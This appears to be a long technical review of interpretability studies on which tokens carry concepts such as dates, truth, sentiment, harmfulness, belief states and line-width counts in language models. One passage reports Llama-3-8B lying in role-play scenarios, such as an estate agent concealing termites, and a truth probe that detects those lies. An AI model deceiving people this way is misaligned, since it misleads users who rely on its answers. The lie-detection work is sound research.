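The differences between the shapes are often small. In a test on resampled data, Llama-3.2-3B's dates scored 2.27 for the circle, 2.21 for the circle with discrete steps, 2.15 for the semicircle and 1.85 for the line. The squared error is 12% for the semicircle and 10% for the circle. The documentation for the software, UKP Lab's *SMDS by Shape Wizards*, warns that an average cross-validation score doesn't show whether one shape is statistically better than another.

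Tiblias and colleagues therefore repeated ten-fold cross-validation five times, using a Friedman test to check whether the shapes ranked consistently and a Nemenyi test to check which pairs differed. On most tasks, the winner was not clearly better than the shapes in second to fourth place. They then applied the same tests to 500 random resamples of the data, which separated the winner from the rest on every task except one with only two labels. But with enough resamples of the same prompts, even a tiny difference becomes significant if it is consistent. The tests therefore show that the ranking is stable, but they don't establish that the model has a circle and no semicircle. Tiblias and colleagues raise the possibility that models use several equally valid shapes at once.

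SMDS also compares only the shapes on its list. If the dates lay on a loop with a sharp bend at New Year, the circle might still fit best because the list has no closer shape. The ripples that Karkada and colleagues predict for open curves of years are not on the list either.

The circle of dates at the final token needs careful interpretation because it depends on how the three dates in a prompt are related. The dates are described as sampled uniformly from the year. If they were independent, the earliest would fall in December in about one of every 1,600 prompts, leaving almost no data on whether the circle closes. But in both sample prompts listed for this task, the three dates are within 30 days of each other, so they are probably not independent. If these prompts are typical, an average of all three dates would form almost the same circle as the correct person's date.

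This would explain why the circle appears at the final token as early as layer 6 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, when the model may not have compared the dates yet. The circle of weekday answers formed there only after the calculation, more than halfway through the network. It would also explain why Qwen and Gemma have good circles even though they answer only 36% and 38% of these questions correctly, little better than choosing one of the three names at random. Prompts with one date in each season would show whether the final token holds the right person's date or a mixture.

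### When only the question changes

Three further tasks keep the same kind of context but end with a different question. In the first, the model has to name the only person who did something in a given season, as in "The only person that mowed the lawn in fall is". The second question is about a warm or cold month, and the third is about a part of the day, such as the morning.

Because of the causal mask, only the activations at the final token and the answer token can depend on the question. In Llama-3.2-3B, dates at the final token form a circle when the question is about who was first, but four clusters fit best, with a score of 7.03, when it is about a season. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that models reshape the circle to suit the task, turning dates into categories when the question requires it. They therefore propose that models reason in three steps, placing each person's date on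 a shape, transforming the shape according to the question, and selecting the answer from the result.

A simpler explanation is that the clusters reflect the season named in the question, which is by definition also the season of the right person's date. In the example, "fall" comes directly before the final token, "is". If attention copies the season's name to "is" in each question, the activations there will form four clean clusters even if the model ignores the dates. Two results support this explanation. The best clusters in Llama-3.2-3B are in layer 2, which is very early for comparing three dates with a season. And Qwen has the higher score, 8.50, although it answers only 26% of the season questions correctly, less than it would by guessing.

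The labels also differ between the questions: days of the year for "who was first", but only four seasons for the season question. With four labels, a projection can show at most four groups, whatever else the activations contain. The circle of dates might still be present at the final token, but seeing it would require fitting the dates themselves in the season prompts. Four labels are also much easier to match than 365. In the resampled data from Llama-3.2-3B, the line and the ordinary circle scored above 6 on the season task too.

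Sorting months into warm and cold gives only two groups, and any two points fit a line, a semicircle or a pair of clusters equally well. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that SMDS can't identify a shape in this case and recommend simpler probes.

The shape at the final token differs between questions, but these prompts can't show that the model made the clusters from the circle. A better test would be a question like "In which season was the oldest person born?", which doesn't name the season, so the model would have to compute it from the date.

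### Whether the model uses the shapes

To test whether the shapes matter to the answer, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the time expression in the first layer:

x′ = x + W⁻¹ε

Here ε is noise in the few dimensions of the fitted shape, and W⁻¹ maps it back into the full activation. The experiment covered dates, seasons and parts of the day. The model gave fewer correct answers as the noise grew, even when the noise was limited to two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise spread over all 3,072 dimensions did more damage at low levels. Accuracy fell least for times of day, probably because the noise affected the token for the minutes and left the hour intact.

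The noise at the month token also disturbed the circle at the final token, which supports the view that the final token gets its dates from the month token. But a rough shape formed again in later layers, so the model may recover part of the date from other tokens.

Mapping the noise through W⁻¹ can enlarge it, so the comparison with random subspaces is fair only if the noise is equally large in both cases. Even then, the comparison shows only that the circle's directions matter, not that the order of the dates does. The test by Kumar and colleagues at the equals sign has the same limit. In the first layer, the activation at "March" is still mostly the embedding of the word, and noise in those directions could make the month harder to recognise. Moving a date along the circle from March to July, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays, would test whether the order matters.

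Tiblias and colleagues also added the noise only at the time expression. At the final token and the answer token, they fitted shapes but did not intervene, so the model may not use the shapes there. Noise in later layers had less effect, which they attribute to information spreading quickly to other tokens. If so, an intervention at the final token would be especially informative.

Tiblias and colleagues also found that models with better-fitting shapes tend to answer more questions correctly. Across tasks in the three instruction-trained Llama models, the correlation between fit score and accuracy was 0.56. The three small models from different families showed almost no correlation (a rank correlation of −0.03). They suggest that many models organise the information well but fail to use it when answering.

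The correlation in the Llama models depends heavily on which tasks are included. It can be reproduced from the published scores if the task about warm and cold months is left out, but it falls to about 0.19 if the tasks about seasons and parts of the day are left out too. Those two tasks have by far the highest scores, probably because they have only four labels, and the Llama models also answer them relatively well. Within a single task, score and accuracy are only weakly related. For dates, Llama-3.2-3B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 have almost the same score (2.50 and 2.48), but the 3B model answers 81% of the questions correctly and the 8B model only 39%. For notable events, the largest model has the best score and the lowest accuracy.

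## Truth, sentiment and harmfulness at the ends of sentences and instructions

Truth has no concept token of the kind that a date or a number has. Each word in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." could also appear in a true statement. Only the whole statement is false, and because of the causal mask, no activation before "Canada" can reflect this. The sentiment of a review and the harmfulness of a request also depend on the whole text, although single words often hint strongly at both. Researchers who study these properties must first find out which token to read.

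### How patching led to the full stop

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to choose which token's activations to study in three Llama-2 models. Their prompt gives two labelled statements as examples, then a third: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The model should continue with "FALSE". A second prompt replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They patched activations from the second prompt into the first, one token and layer at a time, and measured the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" after each patch.

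In Llama-2-13B, activations in three places had a large effect. The first was the city's name, where the activation probably represents the city. The second was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model stores whether the statement is true there. The third was the end of the prompt, where the activations already translate into words like "true".

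Patching whole activations can't establish that the activation at the full stop represents whether the statement is true. That activation might contain "Toronto" and "Canada" separately, and later layers might compare them. Patching it in would then change the answer just as it would if the activation represented truth. But patching did show that the answer depends on these positions, which their ability to attend to the whole statement doesn't imply.

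From then on, Marks and Tegmark gave the model single statements without examples, so the full stop was also the final token, and they read activations there, at layer 15 in the 13B model. The full stop worked better than the word before it, where the plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, placing all those ending in "China" together whether true or false. The full stop has the same embedding in every statement, which was also an advantage for Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines. Only the read position changed in this comparison. A linear probe might still find truth at the last word even when the plots don't show it.

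In the 7B and 13B models, information about the statement gathered at the full stop. In the 70B model, this happened for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why a model would encode truth at a full stop, where it seems to be of little use for predicting the next word. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes later. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. If large models learn truth in the same way, they encode it at the full stop at least partly as pre-caching, to help predict later tokens.

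### One direction or several

In PCA plots of activations from the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the same dataset formed two clearly separate groups. Truth must therefore be among the largest differences between these activations. Marks and Tegmark had kept other differences small by using one template and one topic in most datasets.

Model size and layer affect whether true and false statements separate along the same direction in different datasets. For comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the 7B model's activations clustered by surface features, such as whether "eighty" occurs in the statement. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. A similar progression occurred across the layers of the 13B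 model for statements about cities and their negations ("is not in"). The directions separating true from false in these two datasets were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe fitted only to statements without "not" could learn association instead of truth, and would then misclassify negated ones.

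Their own probe uses the direction

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids of the true and false statements. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. This result isn't decisive, because the true translations are also the more likely text. However, probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially where the true statements are the less likely ones, as with many negated statements. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

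To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ at the last word and full stop of false translations and subtracted it at true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats a false statement exactly like a true one, or the reverse. With θ fitted to statements about cities and their negations, Llama-2-13B scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. This is stronger evidence than the patching results because adding or subtracting θ changes the activation along only one direction.

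Two of the results call for caution. A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, which classifies truth poorly, still reached 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in these translations. In the 70B model, the direction from the city statements scored 0.81 and 0.95 on the dataset for which patching had not shown information gathering at the full stop. Later layers evidently respond to a change at the full stop, but they may normally get the information from somewhere else.

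### Why probes fail on negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the problem with negation by adding a second direction. They read the last token of each statement, citing the patching results of Marks and Tegmark. In Llama-3-8B they chose layer 12, where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group. They approximate an activation a as

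a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and its sense is reversed when they contain a negation.

It follows that the step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements finds roughly the direction t_G + t_P. Whether it works on negated statements depends on

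(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is longer, the dot product is negative, and the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones. If both have the same length, the directions are perpendicular and the probe can't tell true from false negated statements. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers. Marks and Tegmark had seen these three stages from layer to layer.

Bürger and colleagues measured separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is perfectly reversed. The AUROC along t_G was 0.98. On topics left out of the fit, the AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Adding German statements, or statements joined by "and" or "or", did not reveal a third direction of similar importance. Gemma, Mistral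 and Llama 2 models had a similar plane. Bürger and colleagues didn't test whether changing an activation within this plane changes the model's output.

They also examined only one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined the same position in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and t_P was fading. As the formula would predict, a probe fitted to plain statements about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but generalised well in the middle layers.

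The plane that Bürger and colleagues found is therefore probably a stage in the model's processing, which they observed at layer 12. The token position was the same throughout. Switching from affirmative to negated statements exposes the failure, but only at some layers.

### Other models, harder statements and longer contexts

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, changed the model as well. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negations, always at the final token:

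| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold because 0.5 is chance level. They also read only one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B they read layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the failures in that model might disappear if the activations were read a few layers later.

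A change of topic alone does little harm to a truth classifier. When Bürger and colleagues left one topic out of the fit, their classifier was still right on 93.9% of the statements about that topic on average. Classifiers have more trouble with statements that require calculation or counting, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." or a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Poulis and colleagues kept the token position the same and changed the data. They had to use later layers to read the truth of these statements than of simple facts, and probes transferred less well as the number of steps increased.

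Text before a statement can also affect the activation at its end, but the truth direction can still separate lies from honest answers in a longer context. Bürger and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B role-playing scenarios in which it sometimes had a reason to lie, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. At the last token of the reply, their classifier distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly honest answers with 93.8% accuracy, although they had fitted it only to simple statements. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, reached 79%.

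Poulis and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement changed how a probe classified the statement. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a premise can be a good reason to reassess a statement. They also found that adding an instruction to judge correctness changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

None of these three studies tested whether reading from another token position would change the result. Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues justify using the final token with the usual argument from the causal mask. A finding that Marks and Tegmark had established by patching particular models thus became a general assumption, even though their largest model was already a partial exception. Poulis and colleagues mention one study, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, that used many tokens from each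 statement, but it also used more than two labels, so position wasn't the only change.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Unlike truth, sentiment can be a property of a single word. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, fitted a direction at the adjectives of short film reviews, such as "incredible" and "horrible". Five methods gave similar directions, and in GPT-2 Small the direction was present after the first layer. The activations at such words also depend on earlier text. In nearly all of 27 examples with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the sentiment at the negated word had changed sign by layer 10.

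Tigges and colleagues found that the model draws sentiment only partly from words such as "hates" and "loves" when it gives an answer. They gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which John hates parties and Mark loves them, and had it predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Several attention heads took most of their input from the comma after the relevant phrase, not from the verb.

To compare the commas with the words before them, they patched in activations from a story with the preferences reversed, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model attended to each token as much as before. Patching the whole phrases, including the commas, reduced the score difference between the right and wrong answers by 75%. Patching only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words (38%).

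With full stops in place of the commas, their importance grew when Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text about hats and bicycles after each preference:

| Irrelevant tokens after the preference | Effect of patching the full stops, relative to patching the words |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

They call this gathering of information summarization. Something similar happens at the last token of a name, but a comma doesn't complete a concept, and its own embedding contains no information about parties.

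The result was similar for real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues chose reviews that contain at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%, while guessing would give 50%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy by 38 points to 62%, a loss of 76% of the accuracy above chance. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, a loss of 36%. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect.

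The commas thus account for nearly half of the drop in accuracy. Their share is smaller, about a quarter, when measured by the score difference between "positive" and "negative", which fell by 71% when the direction was removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at commas. Neither ratio measures exactly how much sentiment the model stores at commas, because removing the direction everywhere also removes it at the final token, where it would affect the answer wherever the information had come from.

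Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average lowered performance by 19 points, hardly more than removing the sentiment direction did. So almost everything the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction. One direction may not be enough to represent sentiment in general. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to test whether the representation also varies with how a text expresses sentiment.

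None of this makes the last token of a text a reliable place to look for a concept that appears somewhere earlier. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared several ways of detecting concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model for images and text. They measured how strongly each token's activation points in the concept's direction, and then used either one position, the average, or only tokens above a high threshold. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the detections are correct with how many of the concept's occurrences the method finds:

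| Text collection | Random token | Last token | Average of all tokens | Strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The last token was no better than a random one. These concepts, such as joy in the GoEmotions texts, often concern only part of a text, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to the truth of a short statement. But each row used the same data, model and concepts, so the gap comes from which tokens Goldberg and colleagues used and how they combined them.

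### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat template adds special tokens around the user's message, including some after it that mark where the reply should begin. The last token of the instruction is therefore not the last token of the prompt. Both tokens can attend to the whole instruction, so the causal mask gives no reason to expect the two positions to hold different information about it.

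In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether token positions represent harmfulness or refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two are hard to tell apart because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. They therefore computed one centroid for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then checked which centroid the exceptions were closer to. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses should be near the harmless centroid if the position represents harmfulness, and near the refused centroid if it represents refusal.

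The exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last token of the template. This pattern held on average in all three models, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Among the positions Zhao and colleagues examined, harmfulness was clearest at the end of the instruction.

Earlier studies usually read only the final token and often assumed that the refusal direction there also represented harmfulness. The requests, models and layers are the same here, so the difference comes only from the token position being read. A similar division appears in the truth prompts, where the full stop seems to hold a property of the statement and the end of the prompt holds the answer.

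### Following a concept through the layers at one token

Measuring every layer doesn't remove the dependence on position. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, followed seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, through the layers of 35 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept he used pairs of contrasting texts, such as credible and non-credible ones. At each layer l, he measured how far apart the two groups are:

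S(l) = ‖mean_A − mean_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

The numerator is the distance between the centroids of groups A and B. Each trace, tr Σ, is the total variance within a group, so S is large when the groups are far apart compared with their spread. S often has several peaks as l increases. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, S for the order of events in time peaks at layers 4 and 12 of 24. Henry divides each curve at its low points and calls the resulting ranges of layers concept allocation zones.

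He read only the final token. In the August 2026 version, he cites the result of Zhao and colleagues and lists the lack of tests at other positions as a known gap. Without those tests, a rise in S at the final token could mean that the model is forming the concept in those layers, or that attention is moving a concept there that the model formed earlier at another token. In the weekday prompts, structure appeared at the final token many layers later than at the day's own token.

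For sentiment in Pythia-1.4B, S peaks at layer 10. Findings by Tigges and colleagues in related models suggest that S might peak at an earlier layer when measured at an adjective or a comma. Two peaks at the final token could likewise reflect information arriving separately from different tokens, although nobody has tested this.

The token at which activations are read might also matter when comparing models. Henry predicted that concepts would form in a consistent order across models. The first version of his paper reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 in support of this, but when he recomputed it for the second version, he got 0.05. None of his seven predictions was confirmed. If models move concepts to the final token at different depths, reading only that token could hide a common order at the tokens where the concepts first appear. Equally, there may be no common order, and repeating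 the measurements at other tokens would help decide between these explanations.

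## Belief states and character counts that change at every token

In the cases so far, the text gives a value once and it stays the same. A prompt about Monday is still about Monday ten tokens later. Other quantities change with almost every token, such as the number of characters on the current line or the probabilities of several explanations for the text so far. No single token names such a quantity, so it has no concept token.

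Because of the causal mask, reading every position in one long text gives the same activations as reading the final token of each prefix of that text. A researcher who reads only the final token of each prompt gets one value per prompt and can't see how that value changes from token to token.

### A fractal of beliefs in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out which shape to expect before looking for it. They trained a small transformer on the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches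 its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but can keep a probability for each one. These three probabilities are the belief state, η. When the observer sees a token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator (**1** is a column of ones), so the new probabilities add up to one. The first few beliefs are as follows:

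| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

To update its belief from "A" to "A, B", the observer first allows for a possible change of state, which turns the probabilities into 0.7725, 0.1138 and 0.1138. It then multiplies them by each state's probability of emitting B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075), which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing these by their sum gives the values in the table. The same letters in the opposite order lead to a different belief.

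Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new letter maps the triangle into a smaller region inside it, and repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. A network is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident.

The transformer had four layers, 64 dimensions and a context of ten tokens, and it was trained only to predict the next letter. Shai and colleagues ran it on all possible inputs, recorded the last layer's activations at all ten positions, and labelled each activation a with the correct belief b. They then chose one matrix W and one vector c for all positions to minimise

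Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which means a typical error of about 0.02 or less in each probability.

A regression on 64 dimensions might produce a desired shape from unrelated data. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues fitted the map to a random 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error stayed about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the model's predictions improved.

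The tenth position alone would very probably have shown the fractal too, because the 59,049 possible ten-letter sequences lead to beliefs all over the fractal. But it would have left out the beliefs that follow one or two letters, and it couldn't have shown that the same linear map works at every position, which is the better evidence that the model represents its beliefs in one format throughout the text.

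### When the last layer is the wrong place

In Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities of the next letter determine each other. The model needs those probabilities in its last layer, so the fractal there could just reflect its outputs. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where each group of three starts should give 0 and 1 equal probability both before the first bit and after it, but the two belief states imply different things about the bits after the next one.

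RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which share the same prediction for the next bit. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers at a position into one vector. Distances between beliefs in the model then closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), and much less closely matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

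The activations at a token therefore contain information that matters only for later tokens, as we would expect from pre-caching. The last layer should lose this information, because later tokens attend only to the outputs of earlier layers, and so the last layer's output affects only the prediction of the next token. A study of the last layer alone would have found the beliefs for Mess3 but missed them for RRXOR, however many positions it read.

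The RRXOR result is somewhat less secure than the Mess3 result. The joined vectors have at least 256 entries, and ten positions allow at most 2,046 different inputs, so the regression can fit more easily. The cross-validation and shuffling tests were for Mess3. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require this geometry.

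Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they say they have not shown that the model carries out Bayesian updates. The model can't apply the update rule one token at a time, because its four layers allow at most four sequential steps and the sequences have ten tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build the predicted geometry.

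### Estimating a distribution in Llama

These toy processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, nobody can list the hidden states or calculate the correct beliefs. Natural language would also have far more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model could represent its beliefs only in compressed form, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, also generated data from a known process, but they used a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. Their prompts are lists such as "533,460,689,432", with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Every number from 0 to 999 is one token in this model. They read the activations at the commas because that is where the model has to predict the next number. At a number, it only has to predict a comma.

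At the start of a list, the model gave all numbers similar probabilities. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities closely matched the distribution the numbers came from. Sarfati and colleagues compared nine means from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. They also compared standard deviations from 20 to 200, keeping the mean at 500. In a PCA plot of activations at layer 14 (of 16, numbered from 0), the means formed one smooth curve and the standard deviations formed another at right angles to it.

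Linear probes picked the right mean out of nine with an accuracy of 0.87 after the first layer and 0.99 after the last. The high early score may only reflect attention heads averaging over the earlier numbers, which would bring most of the information about their mean to the comma. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked less well on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

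Reading the activations at many commas in one list was most informative when the distribution changed. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean soon moved to 700, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations moved along a corresponding path from one region to another. Reading only the last comma would have shown the activation settled at 700 and missed the wide predictions in between.

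They compared this with an ideal Bayesian observer who assumes that one normal distribution produced all the numbers. After n₁ numbers from the old distribution and n₂ from the new one, this observer expects a mean of about

(300n₁ + 700n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

After 300 new numbers, that is still only 392, with a standard deviation of about 196. Llama adapts much faster. Its updates could still be Bayesian, because a Bayesian observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly. When the distribution switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster at later switches, as if it had learned that switches occur.

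Sarfati and colleagues also steered the activations in the last layer from a mean of 300 towards 500. When they steered in a straight line towards the centroid for 700, the predictions were much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100. The smooth steering of weekday answers gave a similar result and has the same limitation, because it also took place close to the output.

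These experiments support only part of the toy result in a pretrained model. The activations at the commas are arranged in an orderly way according to the distribution the numbers were drawn from, although that distribution isn't named in any token. Sarfati and colleagues found similar curves in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families. However, they describe the shape they found, whereas Shai and colleagues derived theirs before testing for it.

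The word "belief" also means less here. A sample of 100 numbers determines the mean to within about 10, so the curves mostly show which distribution the model predicts, not how uncertain it is about that distribution. As in Mess3, we can't separate the belief from the prediction. The wider predictions after a switch are better evidence of uncertainty. They also vary gradually, unlike the activations at the full stops after sentences about two possible weekdays. All the experiments use numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to ordinary language.

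### Counting characters since the last line break

Many documents, including emails, source code and court rulings, wrap text at a fixed width, and a language model trained on them learns to predict the line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, predicts them. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop needs ten more, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

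The model receives tokens with no information about how many characters they contain, so it has to learn their lengths and add them up. It also has to infer the width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that the model predicted the line breaks well by the third line. They then studied the steps at different tokens:

| Step | Token | Place in the model |
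|---|---|---|
| Count the characters so far | Every token | First two layers |
| Represent the line width | The line breaks | Before the comparison |
| Compare the count with the width | Current token, attending to a line break | About a third of the way through |
| Compare the space left with the next word | Current token | Late, measured at about 90% |

A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, although the counts lie along a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. Activations for neighbouring counts are similar. As the distance between counts grows, their activations point in partly opposite directions, then become slightly similar again.

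The twists help fit many values into few dimensions. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would require either very small gaps or some very large activations. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart and all the activations about the same size.

Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, each important head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent ones. The amount of attention still on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. The head converts this into characters, at about four per token, and adjusts for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads in this layer predict the count with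 an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. They did this at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing that part mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break. The replacements are stronger evidence than the removal because each one corresponds to a particular count.

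The width of a line is represented at the line break that ends it, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two. If x is the activation at the current token and y the one at a line break, the score that determines how much a head attends to the line break is proportional to

(W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices. Before this transformation, the directions for counts and widths are not closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In a boundary head, the matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the score would be their product and would just keep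 growing. The rotation needs a curve, as does the addition of angles on number helices.

One such head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

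A test with inserted characters supports the role of attention between line breaks. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in code diffs. Inserting "@@" in the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more.

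Activations at the final token would have shown the count, the remaining space and the decision, but not where the model represents the line width. Gurnee and colleagues report that their early attempts with probes and patching went badly for related reasons: they did not expect to find the width only at line breaks, and they trained probes on quantities that mixed it with the count. The choice of prompts could also confuse the two. If every prompt ended just before a line break, the count would always be close to the width, and a probe could not distinguish them. Ending prompts in every part of a line would solve this, but finding the width would still require reading activations at the line breaks.

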